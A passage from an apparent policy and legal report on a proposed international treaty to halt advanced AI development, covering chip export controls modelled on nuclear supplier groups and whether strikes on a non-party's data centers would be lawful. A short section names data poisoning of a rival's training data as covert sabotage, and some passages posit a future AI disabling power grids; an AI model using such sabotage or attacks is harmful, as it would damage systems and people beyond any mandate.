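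Gheorghe studied three countries in detail. One was India, which in the 1950s bargained with Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union at the same time. The head of its nuclear program accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging a reactor deal, and India told each seller enough about the others to get better terms. It acquired its first reactors this way, along with American help on the plant that extracted its plutonium.

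South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant from France in the 1970s, when American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with it. The French deal collapsed in 1976. This is good evidence that suppliers can stop a purchase when they act together. But the United States began pressing France before the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had adopted its guidelines, so American influence over its allies may explain the outcome better than the group's work does.

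Romania fits the argument less well. In 1978, after the NSG had adopted its rules, a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for extracting plutonium. It won the contract by offering a lower price and lighter inspections than an American competitor. Gheorghe shows that Romania then stopped buying from the West because it feared inspections of all its facilities. Its nuclear ambitions ended only after its dictator fell in 1989, and his fall may have mattered more than any export rule.

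### When buyers build their own

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, was much more pessimistic about export controls. He argued from the history of centrifuges in twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He thinks access to technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should do more to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

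Kemp and Gheorghe disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Kemp asks what a state could build if it tried, while Gheorghe asks how states actually tried to get a bomb. Most of them bought part of what they needed. Buying is faster and less likely to fail, so blocking sales can still deter a government that is only moderately committed, but it does much less to stop one that is willing to work on a bomb for 20 years.

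India's space program is an example of such persistence. In 1993 the United States, citing the missile regime's rules, pressured Russia into canceling the transfer of technology for a rocket engine that burns liquid hydrogen. India bought a few finished engines and began designing its own, which first flew successfully in 2014. The refusal delayed India by about two decades, but afterwards it no longer needed a supplier.

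India found a substitute for foreign supercomputers much sooner. In the 1980s, when American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers, the United States refused to sell India the model it wanted. India founded a research center, which by 1991 had built a machine from many ordinary processors working in parallel. A chip embargo would have the same weakness if states outside the treaty could combine large numbers of chips that the embargo didn't cover.

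Centrifuges may be a poor guide to chips. The basic centrifuge design dates from the 1960s, and a country can build one with fairly ordinary machine tools. An advanced chip factory needs thousands of specialized inputs, and nobody has built one without foreign equipment. But Kemp's warning still applies in the long run, because if a design stays useful while other countries' skills improve, they will eventually be able to make it. If the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI keeps falling, older and simpler chips will be enough.

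### The charge that supplier groups are cartels

Many developing countries say that supplier groups protect the powerful. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid" because five countries could keep their weapons while others had to renounce theirs. NPT members without nuclear weapons also complain that the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology, but the NSG, which not all of them belong to, later added conditions. Critics have made this case in debates over three UN General Assembly resolutions (Maletta 2025). China, itself an NSG member, sponsored the first in 2021.

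*New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules of that year as a compromise with members that also feared discrimination by the main suppliers. South Africa had objected to making stricter inspections a condition for buying enrichment technology.

Defenders reply that the controls affect very little trade. Reitmann reports that 2% of the EU's exports fall under export controls of any kind, and that governments block 0.04%. The NSG says nearly all its members' refusals concern countries with nuclear programs that inspectors cannot see. A UN report and a review of Resolution 1540, both from 2022, found no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder development.

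Those figures are evidence against the claim that controls cripple ordinary trade, but they leave out sales that companies never attempt because they expect a refusal. They also show little about how controls affect a country that wants one particular technology. Critics are right that the rules favor countries that already have the technology, but equal access to plutonium plants would be dangerous, as defenders argue. India's position has shifted with its interests. It joined the missile regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, and it has asked to join the NSG.

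A halt coalition could answer the charge of unfairness better than the nuclear powers can, because the United States and China would accept the same training ceiling as everyone else, whereas the nuclear-armed members of the NPT kept their bombs. But the two countries would still own the best existing models and most of the chips. If outsiders could get computing power only by renting it from members, the coalition could also look like a commercial cartel able to overcharge them.

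The coalition could weaken that objection by protecting its customers with a reserve of monitored computing power, open to any country that kept within the training limits. In 2019 the IAEA stocked a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan to give similar protection to countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons.

### Fewer makers than in the nuclear trade

By Belfield's count, the chip trade has far fewer sellers to organize, often three or fewer at a step, against 6 to 59 for each dual-use nuclear item. Suppose each maker has a 2% chance every year of making a forbidden sale, independently of the others. With 59 makers, the chance of at least one such sale in a year is about 70%. With six it is 11%, and with three it is 6%. (The 2% is only for illustration.)

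Having few suppliers also creates problems. If one of three suppliers stays outside the group, it can take all the sales the others refuse, so it has more reason to stay out than one of 59 would. Each government that hosts a supplier also knows the group would fail without it, so it can demand a lot in return for cooperating. France got compensation for giving up its South Korean sale, and the Netherlands or South Korea could reasonably ask for the same. The coalition can afford to pay a handful of governments, though paying dozens would be much harder.

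### Could the United States and China run a supplier group together?

Gheorghe's theory suggests that running a supplier cartel would be difficult. She expects a cartel to be strongest when one great power dominates, manageable when two have a mild rivalry, and weakest when several compete fiercely. By 2019 she saw rivalry among China, Russia and the United States weakening the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and Russia supported India's admission, while China opposed it and favored Pakistan. Reitmann adds that members now share less about the sales they refuse, because they don't want to give sensitive information to rivals.

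The Soviet Union and the United States showed that rivals can cooperate on export controls. They helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, while they had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other, and kept cooperating in it through the renewed hostility of the 1980s, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that artificial superintelligence could kill everyone, they would have at least as strong a common interest in preventing its development.

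But the nuclear bargain was easier for the superpowers because it let them keep improving their own weapons. A halt to AI development would require the United States and China to stop as well, so each would have to watch the other as closely as it watched outsiders. Suspicion between the two might break up a supplier group, but a power that has stopped its own program has even more reason to keep a third country from overtaking it.

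Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic about today's controls on China, largely because China is an important trading partner. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany all sell a great deal to it, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Soviet bloc, by contrast, accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. If China helped run the group, the remaining targets would be smaller economies whose business members could more easily give up. China could also use its minerals to support the embargo.

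The more likely danger is that each power would make exceptions for its partners, as both did in the nuclear trade. The MIRI draft guards against this better than the NSG does, because a joint technical body would authorize AI chip sales, rather than each government. Washington and Beijing could still agree to approve chips for each other's partners. The NSG's 2008 exemption for India also required consensus, and China did not block it.

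Consensus also makes it hard to keep a control list up to date. The European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* (2023) found that tensions among members had made the NSG's lists difficult to amend. AI controls would need revising much more often as training methods improve. The United States and China could agree at the start that the limits will tighten every year unless both vote to stop it. The controls would then keep tightening during a deadlock, instead of going out of date as they do in Wassenaar.

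## Whether force against a non-party's data center would be lawful

Refusing to sell chips to a country outside the treaty does not affect the chips it already has. If it used them to train a forbidden model and ignored every sanction, members would have to decide whether to attack the data center, as Article XII of the MIRI draft allows. Most states and lawyers understand international law to permit such an attack only if the UN Security Council has authorized force, the country's own government has agreed to the strike, or the country has launched an armed attack or is about to. A training run above the treaty's limit does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

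### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Some lawyers have read those words as allowing a quick raid that takes no land and removes no government. Britain made a similar argument after its navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission in 1946, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1949. A missile strike on a data center would still be a use of force even if the building were empty.

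Yudkowsky and MIRI's researchers want treaty members to warn non-members before a strike, but such warnings may violate the UN Charter's ban on threats of force. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be, so a warning would be lawful only if the strike itself were lawful.

In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list consent, Security Council authorization and self-defense as the exceptions to the ban on using force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. The MIRI draft relies on self-defense, the only exception that doesn't require anyone's permission.

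### What counts as an armed attack

The leading case is Nicaragua v. United States. In the 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined the country's harbors. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, because Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels there. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks, and that supplying weapons to rebels does not qualify. The court also held that the only limits on how heavily a state may arm itself are those it has accepted. If building up an army does not give a country's neighbors a right to bomb it, building up computing power should not either.

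Training a model is even further from an attack than arming rebels, since it normally hurts nobody abroad while it runs. Corn and Jensen came closest to this question in 2024, when they asked whether the United States could treat China's AI development as an armed attack. They thought it extremely unlikely to qualify as an actual or imminent attack. But they were considering ordinary strategic rivalry, so their answer doesn't settle whether developing a system that might kill everyone would qualify.

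A finished AI system could carry out an armed attack, for example by shutting down another country's power grid in winter. The usual reference on this question is the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber operations that a group of experts published in 2013. According to *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017), the experts agreed unanimously that a cyber operation could be grave enough to be an armed attack, and most would judge this by comparing its consequences with those of ordinary weapons. Treaty members could lawfully defend themselves against such an attack, but the purpose of a halt is to act before anyone has such a system.

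The burden of proof falls on the state that used force. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that self-defense did not justify American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was behind the missile and the mine that damaged its ships. The MIRI draft assumes that any unauthorized run above the limits aims at ASI. That assumption would shift the burden to the target, but it cannot bind a state that has not joined the treaty.

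### Who the attacker would be

Self-defense also requires an attacker, and with ASI it is unclear who that is. Self-defense is easiest to claim against a government that plans to conquer its neighbors with the system it is building. MIRI worries more about a government that means no harm and loses control of what it builds. That would be an accident, and states have not treated accidents as armed attacks. Radiation from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe in 1986, and no government claimed a right to use force against the Soviet Union. Lawyers disagree about how much intention an armed attack requires, but a government that believes its project is safe is hard to describe as an attacker.

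If the developer is a private company, members might turn to the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. The United States and some other countries hold that they may use force against an armed group in a foreign state that is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States relied on this doctrine when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many governments reject it, and Terranova (2023), who considered how it might apply to AI, suggested dropping the "unable" half. The doctrine would give members little support because it concerns groups that attack or are about to, and a company training a model in a country where that is legal has done neither.

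That leaves the AI itself as the attacker. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to a defensive military alliance, such as the Allies of the Second World War or the coalition against the Islamic State. It concedes that ASI is not an external threat like a hostile state, but suggests that one can picture a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a foreign enemy. The comparison works well as an argument for why rivals might cooperate, but it has a legal gap because Germany and the Islamic State had already attacked people when those coalitions fought them, and a system still in training has not.

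### Imminent attacks and possible ones

Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs," but many states accept that a country may defend itself before it is attacked. The usual test comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States that began in December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means." The International Court of Justice has never ruled on whether a state may act before an attack.

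Lawyers separate anticipatory self-defense, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive self-defense, against one that might happen someday. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who has helped draft American letters to the UN Security Council on the use of force, explains that the United States accepts anticipatory self-defense but has never adopted the preventive kind. Even for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its legal argument was that Iraq had broken a ceasefire the Council had imposed.

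Some governments and scholars define "imminent" more loosely. They hold that a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. The Chatham House Principles, drafted by a group of British experts, take account of the gravity of the threatened attack, the other side's capabilities, and the risk of misjudging the danger. The Bethlehem Principles, written by a former British government lawyer, add the probability of an attack and whether a later chance to stop it would do less harm. Nicholas Tsagourias writes in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) that Britain, Australia and the United States have accepted this approach.

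Applied to a non-party, the two tests would probably give these answers.

| What members know | Caroline test | "Last window" reading |
|---|---|---|
| It owns 5,000 idle AI chips | No right to strike | No: there is time for other measures |
| It is repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run, at three times the ceiling | No | No: the world already has that model |
| A company there is training the largest model yet, to sell as a product | No | Very doubtful: nobody intends an attack |
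| Its government says it will use ASI against a neighbor, and training ends in days | Doubtful | Arguable |
| A finished system is disabling foreign power grids | Yes | Yes |

The case in the second row meets the MIRI draft's trigger, but neither test comes close to allowing force there. Members can reasonably accept the draft's ceiling as a safety margin, since nobody knows where the danger begins. But because the ceiling is set well below the danger, exceeding it is poor evidence that an attack is coming.

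Self-defense must also be proportionate to the threat and necessary, meaning that peaceful options have run out. The time left for those options depends on the size of the cluster. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100s would need 58 days for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. If members found out about the run on the tenth day, they would have almost seven weeks for an ultimatum, an embargo and an appeal to the Council. With a million H100s, the same run would take less than six days, and a claim that there was no time to talk would be much more believable.

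### Article XII against these tests

The first paragraph of Article XII bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter and "longstanding precedent," and adds that self-defense against ASI may have to be pre-emptive. The September version, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, makes the same claim. But the parties to a treaty cannot expand Article 51 at the expense of a country that hasn't joined, so a strike on that country would be lawful only if the Charter already permitted it without the clause.

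The second paragraph allows members to act when a state "imminently intends to conduct activities" aimed at developing ASI in violation of the treaty. The law of self-defense requires an imminent attack, but under the draft imminent development work is enough, even if a dangerous system is years away and nobody plans to use it against anyone.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for Article XII are also weaker than they look. Two of them, Chapter VII of the UN Charter and the UN sanctions on Iran, depend on the Security Council. The others show that states have carried out attacks, but not that they had a right to. Stuxnet, a computer worm, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and neither government that reportedly built it has publicly defended it as lawful. Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, rested on a disputed reading of Council resolutions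 about a country that the Council had ordered to disarm. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 are the closest match, but many governments and lawyers called them illegal.

The draft also omits the immediate report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires. Members could easily fix this by sending the attacker's public statement to the Council at once.

The parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but non-parties and the UN Security Council could still do so. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombarding another state's territory, and provides that no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression. The promise is weak even among the parties, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. If a party without a veto destroyed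 a data center and the Council ordered sanctions against that party, the other parties would have to impose them, although they had promised one another not to.

In the worst case, a clause authorizing strikes on a non-party's data center could void the whole treaty, including its chip controls, inspections and training ceiling. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Most lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm, and the commission that drafted the convention gave a treaty planning unlawful force as an example of a conflict. Under Article 44, the parties could not remove the offending clause and keep the rest.

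A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only force that the Charter allows. The drafters could ensure this reading by adding that nothing in the treaty authorizes force contrary to the Charter. That clause would protect the treaty, but the treaty would no longer appear to give members a new right to strike, and it would lose some of the deterrence that Scher and colleagues hope to get from that appearance.

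### Consent given in advance

A government can lawfully invite foreign troops in, as Iraq did in 2014 when it asked for help against the Islamic State. Similarly, if a country outside the treaty discovered that a private company was running a banned project in a rented data center, and could not shut it down itself, it could ask treaty members to do so.

States have also tried to consent to force in advance, by treaty. In 1960 Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each "take action" to restore its constitutional order if someone overthrew it. Turkey cited this treaty when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. Cyprus replied that "action" could not mean military force, since that would conflict with the UN Charter. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. The treaty allowed action only to restore the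 earlier arrangement, but Turkish troops have stayed in more than a third of the island for half a century. The MIRI draft's ban on using an attack as a pretext for annexation is therefore sensible, but the Cyprus case suggests that such a limit may not be enough.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, if its assembly of heads of state decides to. The Union has never used this right. It came close in December 2015, when its security council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to send them without the government's agreement. Burundi's president said that his country would fight them, and the assembly dropped the plan the next month.

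A halt treaty could copy Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act for its own members. Each member would expressly consent to a strike on a forbidden project on its territory, but the members would first have to decide on the strike jointly, which the MIRI draft doesn't require. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent counts if the government in power at the time of the strike objects, but consent is a better argument than self-defense.

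Consent given by joining a treaty does not cover a state that never joined. Morocco stayed out of the African Union until 2017, so until then Article 4(h) gave the Union no right to send troops there. A state that has left is a harder case, but most lawyers would want to see its agreement at the time of the strike. Under the draft treaty, such a state "remains subject to Protective Actions," which could be read as consent that survives withdrawal. But the sentence doesn't mention consent, and a government that had just quit the treaty would surely declare any consent withdrawn.

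### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

The law on countermeasures would not justify force either. Countermeasures are a response to a breach of duty, and a non-party that exceeds the training ceiling has normally breached none. Even if it had, the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of these rules, exclude force from countermeasures. They also require a state, as far as possible, to choose steps it can later reverse, such as blocking a data center's satellite links rather than destroying its servers.

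The plea of necessity looks more promising, because it doesn't require the other state to have breached an obligation. A state may break a rule if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril," and if doing so doesn't seriously damage another state's essential interests. The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Although the ship was outside British waters, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast, and nobody protested.

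The International Court of Justice has also read "imminent" more broadly here than the Caroline test does. In 1997 it considered Hungary's refusal to finish a dam on the Danube that Hungary said would ruin the environment. The court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent once it is certain and inevitable, but it found that Hungary's fears were too uncertain and that milder remedies existed. The broader reading would favor Yudkowsky's position, since he thinks that an ASI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But a court would require proof that the danger is certain, and experts disagree too widely about the risk to provide it.

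Necessity cannot justify a military strike, because it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. A few lawyers have argued that it could still excuse small uses of force short of aggression, and Belgium pleaded necessity at the International Court of Justice in 1999 for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The court never ruled on the argument. Treaty members could invoke necessity with more confidence for milder acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as breaking a trade treaty or jamming a data link.

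### When sabotage counts as force

Cyber operations are the Protective Actions most likely to be lawful. Data poisoning means secretly corrupting the data that a model learns from so that the model turns out badly. Corn and Jensen think this is unlikely to amount to force, and they expect the same of most cyber sabotage. Physical effects matter most, so malware that ruined a training run would probably not be force, but malware that made the cooling fail and set the building on fire probably would be. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, which wrecked machinery, a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has ever called it one.

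Sabotage below that level can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids states to coerce one another on matters that international law leaves each free to decide. Because a non-party has not joined the treaty, its AI policy would normally be such a matter. Corn and Jensen's test is whether the operation is meant to dictate the other country's actions or take away something it has a right to. They think carefully limited operations could avoid doing either.

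The MIRI draft makes it harder to argue that quiet sabotage is not coercive, because it requires the attacker to publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping. That amounts to announcing that the sabotage will continue until the country changes its policy, which is a very clear case of coercion.

States also disagree about whether an intrusion that neither coerces anyone nor causes damage is unlawful simply because it violates sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that no such rule exists for cyber operations, while France and several other states say that one does. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a strict rule protects a country's own systems but restricts what it may do in other countries' systems. This trade-off would be especially sharp for the United States and China as leaders of a halt, because each would want to keep others out of its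 own data centers while being free to intrude into theirs.

Seizing chips at sea raises a similar question. In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped a ship flying no flag and found North Korean Scud missiles bound for Yemen. The United States let the cargo go because no rule of international law stopped Yemen from buying it. A shipment of AI chips to a non-party would have the same protection. Treaty members could board a ship carrying chips with the permission of the country where it is registered, and they could seize the chips in their own ports under their own export laws.

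### Civilian data centers under the laws of war

A state with the right to use force must still choose lawful targets. Once one country strikes another, the laws of armed conflict apply to both, regardless of which had the right to use force. The first big test of how these laws apply to data centers came on March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the facilities were still not working normally eleven days later.

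Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the rules. A building is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. To be a military objective, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that plans operations or runs military AI qualifies. A data center doesn't qualify merely because the armed forces have a contract with its owner, or because a model now in military use was once trained there. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

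By this test, a commercial laboratory training a dangerous model is probably a civilian object. It contributes to no military action, and preventing human extinction isn't a military advantage over an enemy in the ordinary sense. Treaty members would have to show that the other country's forces were using the data center or were going to use the model. A government project to build ASI as a weapon would probably count as a military objective, but a startup that believes it is building a better chatbot would not, even though its work might be just as dangerous.

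Most large data centers serve many customers at once. When part of a building has a military use, the whole building becomes a lawful target, but lawyers disagree about whether damage to civilian servers inside it counts against the attack. The United States and Israel hold that it doesn't. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does, so an attacker must weigh that damage and look for a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against particular servers. If a tenth of a site's 100,000 chips were running the forbidden job and the rest served hospitals and banks, damage to the other 90,000 could make a missile strike unlawful on the Red Cross view but wouldn't count on the American one.

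The attacker may not know how the chips are divided. A lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that cloud systems are often opaque "even to providers themselves," which makes an attacker's duties much harder to meet. The damage can also spread far beyond the data center. An accidental fire at a French data center in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

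The MIRI draft sets a looser standard than the laws of war. It requires attackers to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." The laws of war require every feasible precaution and forbid an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive, even if calling it off means the mission fails. The draft should instead say that those laws apply.

The treaty should also explicitly protect researchers. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Tsagourias defends the killings on the ground that experts who can't easily be replaced may be taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's guidance, however, scientific work is indirect participation, so scientists remain protected as civilians. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than a few hundred people may be essential to frontier AI, so states would be tempted to make the same argument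 about AI researchers. Article XII lists only hardware, facilities and "assets" as targets, but a sentence protecting researchers would remove any doubt about whether they could be targeted too.

### Osirak

In comments that *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces, Yudkowsky accepts that most treaties bind only their signatories, and he calls his proposal, an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory, "extraordinary." His precedent is Israel's destruction of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, on June 7, 1981.

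The legal precedent set by Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor weighs against the lawfulness of striking a non-party's data center. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It also noted that Israel had not joined the NPT, to which Iraq belonged. All 15 Council members, including the United States, voted for the resolution. The American view, as quoted by Just Security, was that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify using force against it. In the debate, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the narrower reason that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

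Yudkowsky's defense of his article depends on the difference between lawful and unlawful force. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is an odd choice as an example of lawful force, because all 15 members of the UN Security Council called it unlawful. The Council imposed no sanctions, however, and some people who condemned the raid at the time were later glad of it.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

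Governments were much more divided when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel told the Security Council that it faced imminent attack and that this was the last window of opportunity. The United States said it was defending Israel. At the Council's meeting on June 22, Russia, China, Pakistan, Algeria and others doubted or denied that the American strikes were legal. Only Israel clearly supported the strikes. Britain called Iran's program a serious threat but avoided the legal question.

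Most international lawyers who commented thought the attacks were illegal. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argued that neither Article 51 of the UN Charter nor any other exception covered them, and scholars who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, called Israel's attack aggression. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, however, defended Israel's legal case. A reply from CERL, a center on ethics and the rule of law, rejected their conclusion but pointed out that both sides took international law as the standard.

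According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Federica D'Alessandra of its Rule of Law Forum thought the legality of the strikes depended on whether Iran was actively assembling a weapon at the time. Supporters of a halt might say that a training run amounts to assembling the weapon. But nobody can say beforehand which training run, if any, will produce ASI, whereas engineers know what a finished bomb will do.

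The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, on a far larger scale. The American ambassador told the Council in a *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that the operation was part of an "ongoing international armed conflict." He cited Iran's missiles, its nuclear ambitions, its support for groups such as Hamas, and hostile acts going back to the seizure of the US embassy in 1979. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) defended the attack as lawful pre-emptive self-defense.

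Critics found this no more convincing than the arguments of 2025. Writing in Just Security, the former drafter of such letters objected that an existing conflict doesn't make a new resort to force lawful. A ceasefire had ended the fighting in June, and Omani mediators expected talks to continue the following week. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, told Middle East Eye that there was no proof Iran's leaders would use a nuclear weapon against either country, even if they had one. In an open letter reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*, more than 100 experts called the strikes a clear violation of the Charter.

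Governments criticized the United States less than the lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it, while Britain, France and Germany did not condemn it but said they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). In the Security Council, Russia and China condemned only the American and Israeli strikes, and others mainly criticized Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The contrast with the unanimous vote of 1981 suggests that the political consequences of attacking a feared program have become milder, at least for a superpower.

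Allies' silence doesn't show that the law has changed. New custom requires states to believe the conduct is lawful, and allies who keep quiet to avoid a quarrel with Washington have not expressed that belief. Even if the American argument succeeded, it would apply to few of the states a halt coalition might want to strike, because it depends on decades of violence between the countries involved. Iran was also a party to the NPT, and the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its obligations. Brazil or the Emirates would have no such record if they trained a large model outside a treaty they had never joined.

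### The case for a wider right of self-defense

The best argument for changing the law starts from the purpose of self-defense. Tsagourias argues that a country threatened with a nuclear attack may be able to defend itself only beforehand, because afterwards there may be no one left to exercise the right. He also relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. In it, the judges stressed every state's right to survival and could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

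If MIRI is right about the danger of ASI, this reasoning fits ASI better than it fits a nuclear weapon. A country can survive a nuclear strike and retaliate, and fear of that deters attackers, but nobody could retaliate after human extinction. The danger of extinction also can't deter a developer who doesn't believe in it. Even a small probability matters because the harm would be so large. A 1 in 100 chance that a non-party causes human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than most estimates of the deaths in the Second World War.

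A halt treaty would also partly answer the usual complaint about preventive war, because its members would accept the limits on AI themselves, publish them and offer inspections to anyone who wanted to prove a project harmless. States may attack AI projects whatever the law is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance, and they propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation. If such attacks will happen anyway, written limits on them could be better than none.

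### Why it could license preventive war

The objection to a rule based on expected harm is that it has no clear limit. If the possible catastrophe is large enough, even a small probability of it can justify an attack on a virus laboratory, a nuclear reactor or a hostile neighbor's missile factory. The Statesman pointed out in its discussion of the 2025 strikes that a claim of self-defense based on speculative threats was not valid when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A government that accepts such a claim from an ally will find it hard to reject when an enemy makes it.

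Every state would also have this right. Without a halt treaty, the largest training runs are in the United States, and a Chinese government that feared them could cite the same rule to bomb a data center in Texas. Most Americans who support striking a rogue cluster abroad would presumably call that an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues don't exempt the United States from their prediction.

The Chatham House Principles treat the risk of a wrong assessment as a reason against acting early. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American and British intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. Informed people disagree widely about the danger of ASI, so whether a data center was a lawful target would depend on which expert the attacker believed.

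The argument for a wider right is persuasive in a situation like the one in the fourth row of the table above, where a government openly intends to use ASI against others and is days from finishing it, but not for a training run just above 10^24 FLOP. If the drafters want Article XII to have a chance of being accepted as law, they should require evidence about the particular project beyond its size, a refused inspection, and a failed appeal to the Security Council.

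Governments that are sure of the danger could also strike without claiming a general right to do so. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to protect the people of Kosovo, it had no authorization from the UN Security Council. An independent commission concluded the next year that the campaign had been "illegal but legitimate." In The Times of Israel, some defenders of the 2026 attack on Iran similarly conceded the legal problems and defended the attack on moral grounds. When Germany's parliament approved the Kosovo operation, Foreign Minister Klaus Kinkel told members that the operation must not become a precedent. Article XII would instead write the exception down in advance as a rule that any member could apply.

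## What attacks on foreign programs have achieved

Even a lawful attack would achieve little if the target state could replace its losses within weeks. No government has openly attacked a data center to stop a training run, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. These attacks usually delayed the programs, by anywhere from a few months to many years. At least one also seems to have made the target's government want a bomb more.

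### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had started it up. The raid wrecked the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. In August, France said it was willing to rebuild the reactor, but a French-Iraqi agreement in 1983 did not provide for it.

Defenders of Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor believe it kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that the attacks on Iraq and Syria postponed both programs for much longer than technical delays alone would have. (It also claims that neither attack caused casualties, but the Osirak raid did.) In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the American political scientist Dan Reiter doubted that the raid substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb,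 partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium.

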